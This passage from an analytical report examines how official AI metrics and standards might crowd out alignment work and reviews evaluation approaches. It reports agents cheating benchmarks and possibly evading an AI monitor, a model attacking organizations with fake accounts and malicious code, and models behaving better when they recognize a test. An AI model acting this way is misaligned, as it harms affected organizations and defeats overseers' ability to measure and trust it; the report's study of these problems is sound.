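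But there is no evidence that this has happened. Few official metrics have carried a reward large enough to make developers reassign staff, and bias benchmarks were not taking over developers' reports either. In the documents that Prandi and colleagues reviewed, all five companies used MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but only two used BBQ, the main bias benchmark. If any scores were displacing alignment tests in those reports, they were more likely scores for general ability, which customers and investors care about without a regulator's encouragement. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a paper by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of general ability.

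Developers also do alignment work that no catalogue requires, and sometimes publish results that reflect badly on their own models. After AISI reported the July incident, Anthropic investigated why its model had behaved as it did and published its findings alongside AISI's. It had also disclosed the four earlier incidents and told the organizations affected. If official scores had replaced its alignment work, Anthropic would have had little reason to do any of this.

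These investigations all come from one company, Anthropic, which also had commercial reasons to do them, since customers do not want an agent that breaks into other organizations' systems. Some alignment testing is not purely voluntary, because the EU Code covers loss of control and California requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither sets an alignment metric, but these rules may have increased alignment work rather than crowding it out.

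The gaps in official lists and public benchmarks have at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | What one would expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Official metrics displaced alignment work | After a metric brings rewards, alignment work falls behind that of similar labs without the reward | No published records of staff time or computing, and few metrics with strong rewards |
| People neglected alignment anyway | The gaps are older than the official metrics | Five of the six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* predate NIST's framework and the AI Act |
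| Alignment is hard to measure | Even labs that test for it get results that experts doubt | Disputes over what recent tests of Anthropic's models mean |

Neglect and the difficulty of measuring alignment explain the existing gaps better than crowding out does. There was little reason for a 2020 exam for language models to test whether a model could evade oversight, because models then could hardly act on their own. Researchers have since become more interested in safety. A survey cited by Eriksson and colleagues found that about 46% of the safety benchmarks it covered had appeared in 2023, although many concerned harmful content rather than alignment.

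Crowding out could still happen. As labs do more voluntary alignment testing, rewarding them for something else could displace more of it. The risk would be greatest for labs that test for alignment with a small team and need good official scores to sell their products.

### What an official alignment metric could achieve

If official lists have few alignment metrics, one response is to add more. The study by Chen and colleagues gives the best indication of what that could achieve. Groups of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it on a small model and saw the score, then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

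For each failure the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved,

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{original score}}$$

The researchers combined these shares using a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose one method achieves 0.6, 0.6 and 0, while another achieves 0.4 on all three. Both have an ordinary average of 0.4, but the geometric mean is 0 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so an agent gains nothing by neglecting a benchmark. A weighted average like the one in ISO/IEC's quality model lacks this protection.

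For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. They also improved results on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases, they did better in open-ended conversations where another AI model probed for the failure. They beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. That comparison favored the agents, since each person's idea got one attempt while the agents' result was the best of about 150. The agents cost about \$4 an hour, while the researchers received \$150 an hour.

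Once a failure has good benchmarks, reducing it can be fast and inexpensive, so a new metric need not take many people away from other work. This is a strong argument for more alignment metrics.

But the study also shows how an official metric could go wrong. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A standard with one honesty score would encourage the same narrow optimization. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score or writing training data that imitated the test. The monitor that caught them was an AI model, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to win could evade it.

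Agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues give as examples new and rare failures, and failures that appear only when an agent works for days. This suggests that alignment work on measured failures could crowd out alignment work on unmeasured ones. If a regulator rewarded low rates of ten known failures, labs could reduce those rates quickly and have less reason to look for others.

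In a further experiment, an AI agent spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Either the agent had found a very efficient method, or the audit missed much of what the full training achieves. No one could tell which from an official score of 65%. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not extend to alignment as a whole.

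### Whether a good score would mean a safe model

Experts already disagree about what the best available tests can establish. In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

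The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions did not change. The objection matters for standards because a metric based on the same methods would share their weakness. A low risk score would be reassuring today, while models' limited ability provides some protection, but the score could stay low as that protection disappeared.

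When AISI investigated the July incident, it repeated the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An official score would have risen under either explanation. The rise would mean safer models if training was responsible, but if the models behaved better because they recognized the test, people could not count on the same behavior outside it.

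Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A questionnaire would have recorded only the correct answer. They found similar results in models from other companies. They also found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and they recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. Bad results in an alignment test are therefore more informative than good ones.

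That difference suggests that an alignment metric could help now if developers use it to find and reduce known failures, provided it combines several tests and some of them stay secret. An official pass mark would be much riskier, because people would take a pass as evidence of safety, which the tests are least able to provide. With a pass mark, the yearly harm $h$ from a wrong metric, in the earlier comparison of acting early and waiting, would be large.

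### What data would settle the question

To find out whether official metrics displace alignment work, researchers would need records that labs do not currently publish. The most useful would show the staff time and computing used for each property every few months, starting before a metric brings rewards. Researchers could then compare, for example, how ten-person honesty teams change in size at labs that face a new bias metric and at similar labs that don't.

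| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that face the metric | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Labs that don't | 10 | 20 | +10 |

Honesty work grew in the first group, but by five fewer people than expected from the comparison group. This would be evidence of crowding out that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss. Shares of staff can have the opposite problem and suggest crowding out that didn't happen. If a lab hired 20 more people for bias work and kept its ten honesty researchers, the honesty team's share would fall even though nobody had left.

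Europe may provide a suitable test. The AI Act's duties for uses such as hiring and credit apply from December 2027, and standards for accuracy and robustness could give some scores legal value. If researchers start collecting records before then, they could compare developers that sell such systems in the EU with those that don't. Because there are so few frontier labs, they would need to include smaller developers, whose staff may respond differently. They would also have to account for labs that use the same model in every market, because this would spread any effect to the comparison group.

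Records of effort would not be enough, because a lab might put less effort into honesty after finding a more efficient method. Researchers would also need an independent measure of alignment that labs are not rewarded for, such as the rate of serious incidents per thousand hours of agents' work. They would need to know which alignment tests each lab dropped, when, and why, since dropping a test because it no longer finds anything would not be crowding out.

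Outsiders are beginning to get the access that this would require. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October 2026 Anthropic started giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and that it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. Evaluators in that position could ask how a lab divided its testing effort before and after an official metric appeared. They would also need similar records from at least a few of the lab's competitors to have a comparison group.

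## Ways to standardize while the science is still moving

Standards bodies and regulators have to set standards before researchers have the records needed to measure crowding out. NIST and others have tried several ways to do this without committing everyone to one metric for years.

### Standardizing the method and leaving the metric open

NIST launched its Zero Drafts project in March 2025 to speed up the writing of AI standards and let more people take part. NIST writes a preliminary draft, collects comments and sends the result to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 takes up the proposal, NIST has no more influence over it than a typical contributor. NIST chose two topics for the trial, AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets.

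The outline of NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) leaves specific test methods to an appendix because the field is changing too fast to standardize them. The standard would define terms and explain how to choose tests for a given purpose. It would distinguish verification (whether a system meets its specification) from validation (whether it meets the user's needs). Suppose a hospital orders a chatbot that must answer 95% of a set of drug questions correctly. The chatbot could pass verification by meeting that target but fail validation because nurses misread its answers and give the wrong doses.

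A standard like this can't lock in a weak metric, but a company can follow it without changing much, which is the weakness Choi found in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces an even more flexible draft, a four-stage method that each organization uses to build its own assessment.

NIST is more specific about benchmarks. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft of AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST analyzed 22 models' results on three benchmarks and found that its statistical models often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

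The best evidence for standardizing methods is how much small choices affect scores. Marie and colleagues moved a BLEU score by more than two points by preparing the text differently, and Stanovsky and colleagues changed refusal rates by changing punctuation. A common method would remove much of this variation whichever metric people preferred, but it would not make a bad metric valid. There is also no direct evidence yet that evaluators who follow NIST's guidance reach better conclusions.

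In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance builds on NIST's draft and is mainly for outside evaluators. It recommends that they define what they want to measure before they test, justify their choice of tasks and metric, and say what the test leaves out. It also recommends that they score every model's answers in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the best it can do. If a language model grades the answers, the guidance recommends checking its grades against human judgments on a representative sample.

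NAAIMES started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. Its guidance leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Honesty and acceptance of correction are largely propensities, so the guidance offers little help with alignment-relevant properties. The network's next guidance will pay particular attention to what agents can do, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Even a body that leaves the metric open may begin with what is easiest to test. NAAIMES warns that automated grading can favor proxies that a machine can score over the property that evaluators care about.

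### Testing the same task more than once

Researchers who commented on NIST's draft in March 2026 wanted it to cover reliability as well as accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that a single test run cannot distinguish between two kinds of AI agent. Two agents could each complete 70% of a set of tasks, but one always fails the same 30%, while the other has a 70% chance of success on every task. If both attempt each task five times, the first succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, and the second does so on $0.7^5$, or about 17%. A company could have people do the tasks that the first agent always fails, but it would not know which tasks to take away from the second.

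The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They calculated 12 metrics of consistency, robustness, the ability to predict failure, and how much harm failures cause. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

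Their comment combines a method with a list of metrics, and the method is much closer to being ready to standardize. Running every task five times costs about five times as much, but the repeated runs are useful whichever metric an evaluator prefers. The metrics are more prone to error. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the answer key marked some correct work as wrong, which made agents look overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, nearly every agent's score for predicting its own failures improved. If that score had already been an official metric, developers might have trained their agents to doubt correct answers.

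### Measuring what people can do with AI

On November 24, 2026, NIST released a draft, SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have access to AI. NIST will accept comments until February 22. The title of the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" because an executive order told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term, so "SI" does not imply that a system is superhuman.

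Uplift studies typically assign people at random to work with or without AI. If 60 of 200 people complete a laboratory task with AI and 40 of 200 complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. These studies measure what happens when people use a system, which a benchmark score does not. But recruiting people and having them do the work is slow and expensive, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results are out.

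In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) also propose standardizing the method. Their proposal is built on four kinds of validity: whether the statistics are sound, whether AI caused the difference, whether the task represents the ability researchers care about, and whether the result would hold elsewhere. A fifth principle covers transparency, repeatability and verification.

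*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies and describes emerging solutions, including shared libraries of tasks and test software with version numbers. Version numbers would let researchers replace a bad task and still know which results came from the old one. A shared library makes studies easier to compare, though it gives developers a fixed set of tasks to train on.

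### Requiring the state of the art

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits developers who sign it to evaluations that are at least state of the art, without naming a benchmark or a passing score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta declined. As NAAIMES notes, an appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a hacking test, a lab would have to show that:

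- the model succeeded through its own skill and not because of a mistake in the setup
- success on the test network says something about real networks
- another team could get similar results

The requirement becomes stricter without a vote as methods improve. This could bring $L$ almost to zero, where $L$ is the number of years a bad metric survives in the earlier comparison of acting early and waiting.

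The drawback is that compliance is hard to prove. Suppose a lab tests a model in March with the best published method, and in June researchers publish a better one that reveals a failure the first missed. The lab could reasonably say that it complied in March, but it is unclear whether it must now test the model again. If a rival had been using the better method privately since January, it is also unclear whether the lab's test was ever state of the art. To settle these questions, a regulator needs dated records of the lab's tests and experts who can agree on what was possible at the time. A fixed pass mark is easier to check because an auditor needs little more than the score.

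Experts may well disagree about whether a method is adequate. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's methods were inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, though Anthropic is among the companies that have published most about such tests. A regulator wanting to avoid these arguments might start accepting one familiar benchmark every time. Labs would soon treat that benchmark as the requirement, and the Code would have produced a fixed metric after all.

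The state of the art can also be poor. NIST (2026) reported in AI 800-4 that validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment are still at an early stage. Without data from actual use, a lab can hardly show that its test results hold in the real world. The lab can still use the best method available, but the regulator should not treat its use as proof that the model is safe.

A lab may also have a reason to keep a stricter test private, because publishing it would raise the requirement for the lab as well as for its rivals. A rich lab might publish anyway if the test would cost smaller competitors more.

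### Keeping the test questions private

Developers cannot easily train a model on test questions they have never seen. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 24, 2026) describes a program based on this idea. Organizations give NIST unpublished datasets, each paired with a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests itself, keeps the questions private, and publishes each model's name, the task, the metric, the score and a measure of uncertainty.

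The program is still small. It opened with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. The first three use data from quantum science, genomics and video, none of which has much to do with alignment. NIST warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* that people should not expect a model to do equally well on new data or tasks.

A developer can also learn through repeated attempts even when the questions are private. Suppose a lab submits 20 versions of a model that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and NIST scores each on 1,000 questions. The typical random error is about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 2.7 points too high on average, and the lab could advertise that version as an improvement. Publishing the uncertainty helps readers notice this inflation, and limiting submissions would reduce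 it.

Keeping a test private also makes its errors harder to find. Outsiders found the errors in τ-bench because they could examine the benchmark. In a private test, only NIST and the organization that supplied the data can find a wrong answer key, and that organization may not want to admit to one. Canada's AI safety institute discusses this trade-off in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. According to UK AISI, the institute favors openness about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold details that could help attackers or leak the test data. NIST could also release questions once it stops using them, so outsiders could check past scores without spoiling the current test.

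The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests run by companies or by outside evaluators they choose. "Entirely" seems too strong, since government institutes also test models. NIST's program would add another neutral tester, but developers still decide whether to submit a model, so those who expect a bad score can decline.

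### Keeping the metric secret too

The US government goes further in its voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release, which President Trump called for in a June 2026 executive order. It has not published the metrics. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

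There is a respectable argument for secrecy in the model of a lab that divides its effort between bias and honesty. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a known reward of 1 for bias work led the lab to stop all honesty work and put two units of effort into bias. Now suppose the lab thinks the regulator is equally likely to reward either property. It then acts as if each carried a reward of 0.5, and

$$m = u = \frac{1 + 0.5}{1 + 0.5} = 1$$

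Total effort is still two units, but one unit goes to honesty, more than the 0.67 the lab would choose without any reward. Uncertainty about the metric has kept the reward from crowding out honesty.

This works only while the lab believes that the regulator can measure honesty. Labs that are tested several times will probably work out what the government looks at, and the best-connected labs may work it out first. Outsiders can't check whether the metric is valid or whether officials apply it equally to every company. NIST's password estimate would have been even harder to correct if Weir and colleagues had not known the formula. Publishing the metric while keeping the questions private gives up some protection against gaming, but it lets researchers find this kind of mistake.

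### Expiry dates and evidence before listing

An expiry date limits how long a bad metric can last, even if no one campaigns against it. The OECD's two-year removal rule is an example. It takes little work to run and probably clears out abandoned projects.

A rule that removes entries only when nobody updates them can leave invalid metrics in place. Under such a rule, a BLEU entry could have stayed for 15 years after the critical 2006 study as long as somebody occasionally added a new software version. A recent date shows that the entry has an active supporter. To show that the metric is valid, the supporter would need new evidence that the score tracks the property it is meant to measure. For the loan model, this could be a comparison of last year's predictions with this year's defaults.

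The length of the period matters too. The table uses the costs from the earlier comparison of acting early and waiting, in which research takes three years and a metric chosen today has a 40% chance of being wrong.

| Metric expires after | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 2 years | \$4.0 million |
| 3 years | \$2.8 million |
| 5 years | \$4.4 million |

The best expiry date for a metric is close to when the committee expects useful evidence, though it will often have to guess when that will be. If the research takes three years, a two-year limit removes good metrics along with bad ones and leaves everyone without a common metric for the third year. A five-year limit would keep a wrong metric in place for two years after the research is in. Expiry also doesn't remove a number from laws or software toolkits that have already adopted it, as happened with the four-fifths rule, so the number can stay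 in use after the original document expires.

A catalogue could instead require evidence before listing a metric. NAAIMES already suggests suitable checks for evaluators choosing a benchmark. They should document whether the benchmark measures the property directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. They should also check that the questions are varied and suitably difficult, and consider whether models have seen them in training.

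Such checks take time. If a reviewer needed two days for each of the more than 900 tools in the OECD catalogue, checking them all would take one person about eight years. Reviews would also miss some bad metrics. Two large studies supported the four-hour rule for antibiotics, but neither covered undiagnosed patients. The evidence has to come from the setting where people will use the metric.

Some of that evidence can come only from use, so a strict rule could keep out promising metrics that nobody has had a reason to try. One compromise would be to list such metrics provisionally, with a clear label and an expiry date. A metric would get a permanent entry only if its users had produced evidence by that date, and regulators could agree not to attach rewards to provisional metrics.

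### Finding out whether a standard worked

None of these arrangements has a record of results, and standards bodies have no agreed way to produce one. Lane pointed out this gap in a 2026 report for NIST and proposed borrowing methods used to evaluate social programs. Evaluators would first write down how a standard is supposed to work: experts draft a document using existing research, organizations adopt it, and adoption achieves some goal, such as fewer errors. They would then collect data on each step, preferably starting before the standard is published, to see where the process fails.

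They would also need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Companies that volunteer to use a standard may already be the most careful, so Lane suggests comparing how much volunteers and other companies change, as in the earlier example of honesty teams. The counterfactual can also be what would have happened under a different standard, which suits a field with several competing metrics.

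Predictive equality, a metric in ISO/IEC's bias report, compares groups' false positive rates. Suppose a new standard tells lenders to calculate it on past loans. The goal is to stop lenders from wrongly rejecting reliable payers more often in one group than in another. But past loans exclude the people lenders rejected, so the official score could improve without much benefit to applicants. As an independent measure, each lender could lend to a small random sample of applicants, whatever its model predicts, and see who repays. The table shows an invented result, with the gap between two groups in percentage points.

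| How lenders measure the gap | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past loans, lenders using the standard | 15 | 5 | −10 |
| Past loans, other lenders | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| Random sample, lenders using the standard | 15 | 11 | −4 |
| Random sample, other lenders | 15 | 12 | −3 |

The standard reduced the official gap by 7 points more than would have happened anyway, but the gap among actual applicants by only 1 point. That would be a Goodhart effect, and the standard would have looked successful in a study that used only the official score. Evaluators could check for crowding out in the same data by looking at something the standard leaves out, such as errors by age. A regulator could deal with self-selection by choosing at random which lenders must start first.

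The random loans would be the main expense. If a lender made 500 of them at \$2,000 each and 30% of the borrowers repaid nothing, it would lose \$300,000. Even then, each group would have only about 175 reliable payers if the groups were the same size. Chance alone could easily move the gap by 4 points, so evaluators would have to pool results from many lenders to detect a 1-point effect.

Lane accepts that full evaluations can be expensive, and that some will be impossible because there are too few cases or too much else is changing. For example, the report cites a plan for a US program of shared AI research resources that set aside \$5 million a year for outside evaluation, about 1% of the program's proposed budget of \$2.6 billion over six years. Studies that use existing data can cost much less. Results may also be slow, since investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to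 20 years to pay off.

Nobody has yet applied this approach to AI standards. A slip in the report shows why an independent evaluator would be useful. Lane writes that standards developed by consensus with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation" and trust, which is one of the claims the evaluation is supposed to test.
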